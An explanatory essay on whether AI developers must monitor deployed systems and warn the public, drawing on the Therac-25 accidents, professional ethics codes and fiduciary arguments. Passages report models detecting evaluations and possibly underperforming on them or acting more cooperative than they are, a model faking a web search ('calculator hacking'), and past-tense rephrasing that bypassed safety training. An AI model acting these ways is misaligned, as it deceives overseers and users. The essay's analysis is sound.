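# AI developers' duties to check their systems after release and to warn the public of dangers

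## What the duties to check and to warn are, and why testing before release is not enough

Once an artificial intelligence (AI) system is in use, its developers may have a duty to check how it performs and affects people, and a duty to warn others if they find that it is dangerous. Makers of medical devices have worked under both kinds of rules for decades. Professional codes, moral arguments and statutes sometimes differ on whether AI developers have similar duties.

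A developer can meet either duty without meeting the other. Suppose a company studies its chat logs and finds that some users have come to depend on its chatbot in ways that hurt them, but does not tell the public. Another company prints "this system can make mistakes" under every answer but never counts the mistakes. This is a limited warning, because readers still cannot tell which answers to distrust or how often. A developer usually has to measure a problem before it can give a warning specific enough to act on.

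### Terms

The developer is the organisation that builds and releases an AI model or system. EU law calls it the "provider", and Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, defines the term to include individuals and public authorities as well as companies. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses someone else's system. The developer knows the model, but the deployer tends to be the one that sees the system's effects, such as what happened to a patient.

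Post-deployment verification means checking, after release, whether a system does what its developer said and what effects it has. The main method is monitoring, which is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use. Both task performance and social impact need checking. Social impact means effects on people and institutions beyond task performance, such as dependence, discrimination or job loss. For example, a hiring tool can rank applicants as quickly as its developer promised and still pass over qualified women.

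A hazard is a condition that could cause harm but has not yet done so. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for actual harm and classes potential dangers as "hazards". The harms that count, as listed in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, include injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Near misses are worth logging whatever they are called, because they reveal the same faults as accidents do, before anyone is hurt.

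An incident report is a notice of an incident to an authority, and it may stay confidential. A public warning is a notice of a danger to users, affected people or the public at large. A regulator can use an incident report to look for a pattern across many products, but a person about to use the system never sees the report and so can't act on it.

### What tests before release leave open

Most developers of advanced models test them before release. These tests are useful, but they have limits that more effort only partly removes. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that the tests mostly take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use. They add that AI outputs typically vary even when the input stays the same. A model that answers a question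 safely in a hundred trials may answer it dangerously in a later one.

A model can also score well on tests and still behave badly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evaluation gap" and describe an example in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

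Testing before release can also miss ways people will use a system, because testers can only try the uses they think of. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, got round a model's safety training. Developers could at least write down the misuses they can foresee, but most organisations do not do this systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

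Another difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes two ways this can distort results: a model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may act more cooperative than it is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI showed transcripts to a separate copy of the company's GPT-5.2 model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. This shows that the model can detect tests when asked, but not that it behaves differently in them. GPT-5.2 also reasoned, unprompted, that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from tests of whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, compared with 0.018% in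 real traffic.

Williams and colleagues also tried to improve testing before release by replaying real conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the misbehaviour. Replay predicts real rates of misbehaviour better than older methods. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, in the categories where both methods applied.

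The replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. But they could only discover the error by measuring again after release.

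Better engineering will not help as much with rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of turning up in a replay of one million. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If each had one conversation a week, that failure would occur about 70 times a week. Replaying old conversations is also a poor guide to abilities that the old model lacked, because users were not yet asking for them. Behaviour also changes after launch, so a forecast that was right on release day can be wrong some weeks later. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions make that comparison less clear.

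### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, ran on conventional software, not AI, written by a single programmer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it is known to have given six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They had to infer much of what happened inside the manufacturer, but what it told its customers is well documented.

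Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 and installed eleven. The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, which had to pass through equipment on a rotating turntable before it reached the patient. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that prevented this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the analysis. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, with no justification.

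The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A woman told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, where a normal single treatment is about 200. Still phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient lost a breast and the use of her arm, and she sued in November. AECL did not open an investigation then. It later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the accident to it before the lawsuit arrived in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". Other evidence indicates that AECL was officially notified of the lawsuit in November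 1985.

In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the display read "no dose". The operator was used to harmless stoppages and kept pressing the key to proceed. This time AECL sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the fault, and the company settled on a faulty switch as the likely cause. AECL wrote to four US hospitals telling them to check the machine's alignment by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been injured. After modifying the switch mechanism, it told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But it told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause.

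That reassurance misled hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985. When the hospital asked AECL about it, the company sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not be responsible and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had ruled out a malfunction because of the claimed improvement in safety.

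In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron, and started treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The hospital had no manual that explained it. Leveson's later retelling, *Medical Devices*, adds that AECL, the manufacturer, had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The display showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the message, and reportedly said an overdose was impossible. According to the hospital physicist, they also said AECL knew of no other overexposures. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received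 a fatal dose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the overdose occurred when someone edited the prescription within about eight seconds. AECL could not reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast to type.

On April 15 AECL sent the FDA an accident report. The same day it wrote to every hospital with a Therac-25, telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove the key cap and tape the switch open. The letter gave no reason, so a hospital could not have learned from it that the machine was killing people. Two weeks later the FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard and its tone did not match the urgency.

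The sixth overdose happened in January 1987, again in Yakima, because of a different software error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable. A patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April. In February the FDA told AECL to advise all its customers to stop routine use. The final repair plan included an independent sensor on the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

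In AECL's defence, its engineers looked for the faults in good faith and did not find them. An FDA official, quoted by Leveson and Turner, thought testing was unlikely to catch every error that depends on such exact timing, and the machines had run for thousands of hours without accident. This excuses the release more than it excuses AECL's conduct afterwards. Failing to reproduce a fault does not show that the fault is impossible, and AECL could have told one hospital that another had reported a burn without first diagnosing the cause. Its failures to check and to warn also made each other worse. Because AECL did not follow up complaints, it could keep telling hospitals that the machine was safe, and hospitals that believed this had less reason to send it the evidence that would have proved it wrong.

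A developer that wants to do better has to answer four questions in order. The first is whether it has a duty, and whether that duty comes from law, a professional code or only conscience. The second is what to measure, given that AECL's own display showed underdoses while patients were being burned. The third is whether the finding calls for a warning, even if nobody can yet explain the cause, as after Hamilton. The fourth is whether to tell the regulator, the organisations that run the system, or the patient.

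## What professional ethics codes require

Several professional societies have codes of ethics that apply to individuals who build AI systems, but not to companies. The codes broadly agree that a professional who sees a danger should report it, and some add that developers should keep checking a system once it is in use. The codes are vaguer about who should receive the report.

The most detailed code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing. ACM (2018) addresses it to all "computing professionals", including students, teachers and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". It consists of short principles, each followed by guidance, and most of the material on checking systems and warning the public is in the guidance.

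### Checking a system in use under the ACM code

Under principle 2.5, professionals should evaluate systems and their impacts thoroughly, with "extraordinary care" for machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should not deploy it unless they carry out "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use". This condition probably applies to every general-purpose AI model, since even the replay method of Williams and colleagues badly underestimated one kind of misbehaviour. The word "frequent" is the weak point, because developers could claim to comply whether they review their models every day or once a year.

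Principle 3.7 covers systems that have become part of the infrastructure of society, for example in healthcare, government or education. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users seems to qualify. Organisations that develop such systems should continually monitor how society uses them, because their responsibilities may change as adoption grows. If no suitable standard of care exists, professionals have a duty to make sure that someone develops one. But the guidance mentions adoption and use, not effects. A company could know which hospitals use its model, and for what, without knowing whether any patient was worse off. To find that out, it would also have to follow principle 2.5, which does mention impacts.

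Under principle 2.9, which covers security, professionals should plan for monitoring, patching and vulnerability reporting, because threats change after a system goes live. They should also make sure that people affected by a data breach are told "in a timely and clear manner" and advised on what to do. Under principle 3.6, long before support for an old system ends, they should warn users of the risks of continuing to use it.

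These two rules are the ACM code's clearest duties to warn users directly. Neither covers a system that is secure and up to date but harms its users. For example, no clause specifically requires developers to notify users if a chatbot encourages their delusions, although developers should notify them if it leaks their messages.

The privacy clause can also make checking harder. Principle 1.6 limits collection to the minimum personal information necessary and bars using it for a new purpose without the person's consent. A developer that reads stored conversations to count signs of emotional dependence may be using them for a new purpose, because users typed those messages to get answers. The developer can reduce the problem by asking for consent or by removing identities before anyone reads the messages. ACM leaves the remaining conflict to professional judgement, with the public good as the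 paramount consideration.

### Reporting a danger under the ACM code

Under Principle 1.2, a computing professional must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". The cause doesn't have to be known first, so an engineer at the maker of the Therac-25 who heard about the burn in Hamilton would already have had something to report. The guidance adds that "capricious or misguided" reports can also do harm, so a professional should assess the situation carefully before making one. If leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle.

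Principle 2.5 has a higher threshold and firmer wording. Issues that might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties", whereas most of the code lists what professionals "should" do. ACM does not define "appropriate parties". The Therac-25 engineer could have told a manager, the regulator, the other hospitals or the patients. Telling only the manager would arguably have met the requirement, even though the other hospitals would not have been warned.

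Principle 2.5 lists the public among those to whom professionals owe objective evaluations, and under principle 2.7 professionals should help the public understand computer systems, including their limitations and vulnerabilities. But 2.7 is mainly about education, so an engineer could satisfy it by giving a talk on why language models make things up. It would be much more useful to a patient to learn that a particular model has been giving wrong doses for a particular drug.

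Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Principle 1.7 protects trade secrets, research data and business strategies, except where they are evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, the professional should disclose the information only to "appropriate authorities". Suppose an internal study finds that a small share of users become more isolated the longer they talk to a companion chatbot. The finding is not evidence of a violation, so on a plain reading the staff should keep it confidential. If the company then tells customers that its product reduces loneliness, it has arguably violated the honesty principle, 1.3, and the exception applies. Staff could then take the study to the appropriate authorities, but an employee who took it to a newspaper would have to argue that the public good outweighs principle 1.7.

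Earlier drafts were less strict. In ACM's side-by-side comparison of its second and third drafts, both versions of 1.7 let professionals break confidentiality whenever the law or "another principle of the Code" required it. They limited disclosure to authorities only for user data that staff saw while running a system. The final version applies that limit to all confidential information.

### How the ACM text changed between 1992 and 2018

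The ACM's 1992 code of ethics had 24 "imperatives" and did not mention machine learning, but it already included a duty to report danger and a reference to whistle-blowing. The ACM began revising the code partly because members kept asking how it applied to new technology. *Making a Positive Impact*, an article the drafters published in Communications of the ACM in December 2016, reports that many recent questions to the society's ethics committee had concerned AI, machine learning and robotics.

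The first draft added two clauses. One made the public good a central concern in all computing work, as a way to settle conflicts between other principles. The other, clause 3.7, covered systems that become part of society's infrastructure. The first two drafts limited the duty to report to people at work and to risks of "serious personal or social harm", but the final text has neither limit.

The first draft directed reports of danger to "those who have opportunity and/or responsibility to resolve them". The final text has only "appropriate parties", which is probably worse because the older phrase gave readers a test they could apply. Under that test, a hospital that can switch a machine off and a user who can stop following a chatbot's advice would both have a claim to be told of a danger, because both have an opportunity to resolve it.

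The sentence on machine learning first appeared in the second draft, in 2017, and referred to "self-changing systems". In Communications of the ACM that year, the drafters described growing concern about algorithms that "emerge from machine learning rather than directly from algorithm designers". They did not explain how this led to the duty to reassess, but the connection is fairly clear. If no person wrote the rules a system follows, its makers cannot learn everything it will do by inspecting their design, so they have to watch it in use.

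The same drafters turned down requests for AI-specific principles, arguing that people could derive the right conduct from the general principles and that ACM could update supporting materials more easily than the code. In *ACM Code of Ethics*, their early 2018 article on the third draft in Communications of the ACM, they similarly preferred language that would also fit technologies not yet invented.

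The final text nevertheless names machine learning, and it changes "should be reported" to "must be reported". The drafters' articles came out before these last edits and so do not explain them. Naming machine learning matters because many language models do not learn from each conversation, and their internal parameters stay fixed until the developer issues an update. Such a model is still machine learning, even if a developer could have argued that it was not "self-changing".

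### The other codes

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted its own code in January 2019. AAAI copied the ACM text almost word for word, replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". The clauses on reassessment, reporting and social monitoring are the same.

The most relevant difference between the ACM and AAAI codes is in privacy. ACM asks professionals to use personal information only for "legitimate ends" and without violating people's rights, whereas AAAI asks them to follow applicable laws and regulations. AAAI's wording may make it easier to study chat logs in countries with weak privacy law, although AAAI kept the rule about consent for new purposes. AAAI added no duties for problems particular to AI. For example, its code does not address open-weight models, which anyone can download and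 run where the developer cannot monitor them.

Other societies have based their codes on ACM's too. An international federation of computing societies used the ACM code as the foundation for the code it launched in 2020, and South Africa's institute for IT professionals, IITPSA (2021), adapted its own code from the federation's. Because these codes all derive from the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks.

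The older software engineering code, the *Code of Ethics*, was written jointly by ACM and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and carries a 1999 copyright. Clause 1.04 requires software engineers to disclose to "appropriate persons or authorities" "any actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe comes from software, even if they have no proof. Clause 6.08 makes them responsible for detecting, correcting and reporting errors, and clause 3.15 requires them to treat maintenance as seriously as new development. These clauses imply some checking after release, though not of effects on society.

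The software engineering code's confidentiality rule leaves more room for a public warning than the ACM code's. It requires software engineers to keep information private only where this is "consistent with the public interest" and with the law, and it does not require that disclosures go only to authorities.

The parent institute, the IEEE, has a much shorter code, and its members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Of the five main codes, only this one includes the word "promptly" in its basic duty to disclose danger, and speed matters a good deal when a product already has users. But this sentence does not specify who should be told. Members also promise to improve society's understanding of new technologies, including "intelligent systems". The code contains no explicit duty to monitor anything.

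The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires US engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". This rule works well when an engineer says a bridge is unsafe and a manager orders it open anyway, but less well for AI, where often nobody has asked for the engineer's judgement, or the danger emerges months after the decision to release.

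NSPE's code also bars engineers from making statements that omit a material fact. This rule could apply to a misleading warning, such as the Therac-25 letter that did not mention the overdoses.

| Code | Who is bound | What triggers the duty to report | Who must be told | Is the public named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2018 | All computing professionals, but only members face sanctions | Signs of a risk that might cause harm (1.2); issues that might result in major risk (2.5) | "Appropriate parties" | For evaluations and education, not for reports of danger |
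| AAAI, 2019 | AI professionals, but only members face sanctions | Same as ACM | Same as ACM | Same as ACM |
| IEEE Computer Society and ACM, 1999 | Anyone claiming or aspiring to be a software engineer | A reasonable belief that software poses an actual or potential danger (1.04) | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | As people to protect, not as recipients |
| IEEE | IEEE members | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | Not specified | As people to protect, not as recipients |
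| NSPE, 2019 | Engineers | Someone overrules the engineer's judgement and endangers life or property | Employer or client, and another authority where appropriate | As people to protect, not as recipients |

None of the five codes contains an explicit instruction to warn the public about a specific danger. This omission is defensible because the codes address individuals, who may see only part of the evidence, and a mistaken public alarm could lead people to abandon a system that helps them. A company can gather the rest of the evidence and reach all its users at once, so it is usually better placed to issue the warning. But the company is not a member of the professional society whose code its employees are supposed to follow, so that code does not bind it.

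### What force the codes have

NSPE addresses this gap in a closing note. Because "real persons" perform professional services and set the policies of businesses, the form of a business should not affect whether individuals comply with the code. ACM similarly tries to reach organisations through their leaders, who should adopt policies consistent with its code and reward people for following them. The head of an AI company who ignored a report of harm would be acting against the code. It is less clear who has breached it when no one person is responsible for the failure. If one team collects complaints, another owns the model and a third writes to customers, all three can follow their instructions without anyone sending a warning.

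The penalties are also mild. Under its 1992 code, ACM's only sanction was expulsion, and the drafters of the 2018 version wanted lesser sanctions for lesser violations. They confirmed in their article on the second draft that ACM would apply its compliance rules only to members and ACM events. AAAI can suspend or expel members, and IITPSA can sanction its own. The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) describes how IEEE overhauled its handling of complaints, appeals and sanctions in April 2021.

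Building AI requires no personal licence, so an AI researcher whom ACM expels can keep doing the same work, unlike a doctor who loses a medical licence. Many people in the field have never joined a professional society.

A code could still work by persuasion. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations drawn from online forums, an earlier study and two scandals, and for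 each chose one of two actions or "unsure".

ACM's code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the link nor stayed on the background page for at least 30 seconds. Of the 105 professionals, 51 had heard of ACM and 39 knew that it had a code of ethics.

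This is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The control group also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no mention of ethics. It also measured only what people said they would do. Reading a code once, for an imaginary employer, is quite different from working for years among colleagues who take it seriously.

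The experiment was also small. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would reliably have detected only gaps of roughly 25 percentage points or more. In a situation about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose option A, against 59% of those who did not. Among students the figures were 79% and 68%. Gaps of this size could easily be chance, and the published table does not identify option A. The study can rule out a large effect on reporting, but not a modest one that would matter across a whole industry.

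McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments from other fields that found people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, and others that found no effect.

One situation in the study resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and cut pollution only while they were running. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to be willing (p = 0.013). The researchers had not randomly chosen who knew about Volkswagen, so the students who followed the news may have been more cautious to begin with. Still, the result suggests that teaching developers about cases like the Therac-25 could do more than giving them a list of principles.

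The real Volkswagen case shows a further limit of ethics codes. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers there objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. They recognised the ethical problem but lacked either the willingness or the power to take it further, and a code that only improves judgement would not have given them either.

### Should AI work become a licensed profession?

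Governments could give the codes legal force, as many countries do for medicine and parts of engineering. People who build or approve AI systems would have to pass an exam, hold a licence and follow a code, and a board could take the licence away.

The best argument for licensing is that a licence gives an employee bargaining power. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code forbids engineers to sign or seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the client insists, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. Where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal, the client can't avoid the problem by hiring another engineer, who would risk the same penalty. A law could similarly require a licensed person to approve each release of a powerful AI model, and to renew the approval every few months after reviewing the monitoring data. A company could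 still dismiss someone who refused, but it could not release the model until another licence holder risked their own career by approving it.

Licensing would also attach the duties to check and to warn to a role. At present, a promise to monitor a model can lapse when the person who made it changes jobs. If the role were licensed, that person's successor would take on the obligation to look at the data.

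Opponents reply that nobody yet knows what the exam should cover. An engineer can check a bridge against established load standards, but few comparable standards exist for emotional dependence on AI or for rare failures in a model with hundreds of millions of users. ACM itself opposed licensing software engineers around 2000, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. US engineering boards offered a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013 but dropped it after 2019 because fewer than a hundred people had taken it. AI changes faster than most software, so a syllabus could be out of date before the first candidates graduated. A licence based on weak standards might even do harm by reassuring the public without making anyone safer.

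Medicine is also an imperfect comparison, because a doctor treats a particular patient and can see how the patient responds, while an AI developer may never meet its users. This makes the developer more like a drug manufacturer, and governments control drug manufacturers mainly by regulating the company and the product rather than by licensing every chemist. Engineering is a weaker precedent than its supporters suggest, because most US states exempt manufacturers' in-house engineers from the licence requirement, and those engineers are the closest match to an AI company's staff.

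Broad licensing would also burden the wrong people most. A student who publishes a small model might need a licence, while an executive who overrules a safety team would not, unless the law covered management decisions. If penalties applied to individuals, a company could let a junior licence holder take the blame for a decision their superiors made.

These objections are strong against licensing everyone who works on AI, but weaker against licensing the few people who approve the release and continued use of the most powerful systems. Those people are easy to identify and already make these decisions. Existing professions can also tighten their own rules without waiting for a new profession to form. The Institution of Civil Engineers, a British body, overhauled its conduct code in April 2026 and gave the rise of AI as one of the challenges behind the change (ICE, 2026). Unlike the civil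 engineers who rely on AI tools, the people who build those tools usually have no professional body to answer to.

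## Whether developers owe a duty to check, and how far it reaches

Professional codes bind individual engineers, so any duty an AI company has to check its systems after release must come from the law or from moral argument. Ethicists have made three moral arguments for such a duty. The first starts from what only the developer can see, the second from the idea that releasing a new technology is an experiment on the public, and the third from the trust that AI companies invite. The arguments differ in whom the duty would protect and in where they are weak.

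### Harms that nobody else can see

Some harms build up too slowly, or spread too thinly across a population, for the people affected to notice them. The developer often holds the records in which these harms would show up. A company ought to find out whether its product is hurting people if it can do so at reasonable cost and nobody else can.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes harms that build up slowly. A chatbot can confirm a vulnerable user's delusions over several weeks, or a lonely user can grow so attached to it that their human relationships suffer. Each reply may look helpful to the user, who reads one exchange at a time, but the developer can look across months of them.

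Thinly spread harms are also hard to see in a small group of users. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in a given month, and a chatbot raises this to 1.2 in 1,000 among its users. A doctor with 50 patients who use the chatbot would expect a crisis about every 17 months instead of every 20, and would not notice the change. A developer with a million users would expect 1,200 crises a month instead of 1,000. Chance alone typically moves that number by only about 30, so the increase would stand out. This assumes that the developer can recognise a crisis in its logs and knows what the rate would have been without the chatbot, and neither is easy.

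People outside the company can sometimes see such harms too. Lange cites research on Replika, a companion app whose maker changed its behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the app's online community then rose roughly fivefold, which outside researchers could measure. But that was a sudden change among people who discuss the app in public. A slow decline among people who never post about it would leave outsiders much less evidence.

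Being able to check a system does not by itself create a duty to check it. Someone who owns a telescope has no duty to watch the sea for ships in distress, but a developer is in a different position because it made the product. In *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019) draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On a strict view, people are responsible only for harm they caused and intended. Nissenbaum loosened both conditions, so that people are responsible if they were one significant cause among several and failed to take adequate precautions. Without this change, Wolf and colleagues argue, people could easily excuse carelessness by saying they did not know the consequences.

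### Release as an experiment on society

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering is a form of social experimentation. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed the idea into a set of conditions. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

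Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows how it will affect society, but it may be too entrenched to change by the time its effects are clear. Better forecasting helps but will not remove every surprise. The alternative is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. Release therefore exposes people to risks that nobody yet understands, which is acceptable only under certain conditions, including monitoring.

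Martin and Schinzinger's main condition was informed consent, which Van de Poel thinks can't work for most technologies. A developer cannot identify everyone its product will affect, and even if it could, any one of them could veto the product, however much the others stood to gain. The information they would need may also not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf, but if a majority of the group is enough, the people who voted no have not consented.

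Van de Poel adapted the rules for research on human subjects to technology. He took the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule, sorted them under general principles such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, and turned them into sixteen conditions. Among other things, someone must monitor the data and risks while addressing privacy concerns, be able and willing to change or stop the experiment, and scale it up deliberately to avoid large-scale harm. It must also be clear who is responsible for each task. A company that offers a new chatbot to millions of people on its first day has not scaled up deliberately, which makes monitoring more urgent.

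Critics can reply that "experiment" is only a metaphor. A scientist stands outside an experiment, controls its conditions and can usually end it, while an AI company competes in the market it is supposedly studying and cannot undo its effects by switching off a server. Van de Poel accepts that these experiments often have no distinct experimenter, and therefore asks for a clear division of responsibilities. Even if releasing an AI system is not literally an experiment, it exposes people to risks that nobody fully understands, and research ethics is strict because researchers do the same.

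A more serious limit is that the argument can stop applying as experience accumulates and a technology becomes less experimental. Van de Poel considers nuclear power no longer experimental in some respects after more than fifty years, but still experimental in storing waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, developers now know a good deal about chatbots' factual errors but very little about how ten years with an AI companion affects someone who started at age twelve. New models also restart part of the experiment because they may behave differently. Van de Poel allows stronger moral reasons to override the conditions.

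In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) worked out what the conditions would require for trials of AI in education. If learners use a tool while no researcher is present, the tool needs a visible way to report problems. From level four on a six-level scale of automation, where teachers start to hand over oversight to the software, researchers must actively ask about problems. Dekker and colleagues wrote these procedures for researchers and ethics committees, but companies could apply the same reasoning, since a developer can rely less on complaints when people supervise its system less.

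### The fiduciary argument

A fiduciary makes decisions for someone who can't easily check those decisions, as a trustee does with an heir's money. The law holds fiduciaries to a higher standard than ordinary sellers. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants are fiduciaries for people who use those assistants over long periods.

The developer keeps control over much that affects these users, such as the assistant's personality, its memory and when it intervenes in a conversation. Users cannot protect themselves, because they have no access to the training data or the monitoring systems. They also rely on the assistant more as they tell it more. Lange accepts that power over someone's interests is not enough to create a fiduciary relationship, since employers have such power over employees. The deciding factor is an undertaking, the legal term for taking on the job of acting in another's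 interest. Developers do this through design rather than contract, by building an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned, and so inviting people to rely on it.

Fiduciaries owe duties of loyalty, good faith, care and candour. Care and candour are the most relevant to checking and warning.

The duty of care requires competent and informed judgement, which includes a duty to investigate. A developer that could detect a pattern of harm but does not is in breach, even if nobody could have prevented the harm or the developer's decisions turn out to be right, because, in Lange's words, "the not-knowing is itself the violation". Similarly, a trustee who never opens the bank statements has failed the heir even if the investments do well.

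The law usually limits a duty to investigate to what is reasonable, and a developer has an interest in concluding that monitoring is unreasonably expensive. Lange would therefore have outsiders with no commercial ties to the company review its cost estimate. They would see its monitoring systems and cost models and could publish their findings. A developer that called monitoring infeasible without submitting to such a review would not meet the standard.

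The duty of candour requires the developer to tell users the facts they need to protect themselves, at the start and whenever their risk changes materially. Lange doubts that warnings at sign-up do much good. A user who reads that an assistant tends to flatter people may forget it, or may assume that a given compliment is sincere, so the assistant has to behave candidly as well.

The undertaking is the weakest step in the argument for a fiduciary duty. Shop assistants can also be attentive, but nobody considers them fiduciaries when customers rely on their advice about shoes. Lange answers that the strength of the undertaking depends on what the product is for, how much it invites people to disclose and how long they use it. Companion apps are the clearest case, but a general-purpose assistant that someone has customised and used for months also qualifies. Because these are factors to weigh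 rather than a test, developers and users could easily disagree about where the threshold lies.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether companies can opt out of fiduciary duties. Some regard these duties as default contract terms, which would suggest that a company could remove them in its terms of service. Lange does not settle this theoretical dispute, but notes that the law typically enforces fiduciary undertakings even if a contract disclaims them.

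The fiduciary argument also covers only users. A woman whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never have used it or relied on it, but the experiment argument covers her because she bears the risk.

The best-known objection to fiduciary duties for technology companies predates Lange's proposal. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin suggested treating companies such as Facebook as "information fiduciaries" for their users. Khan and Pozen (2019) replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that this would divide the loyalties of directors, who already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, because what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders. They also feared that the fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from stronger reforms.

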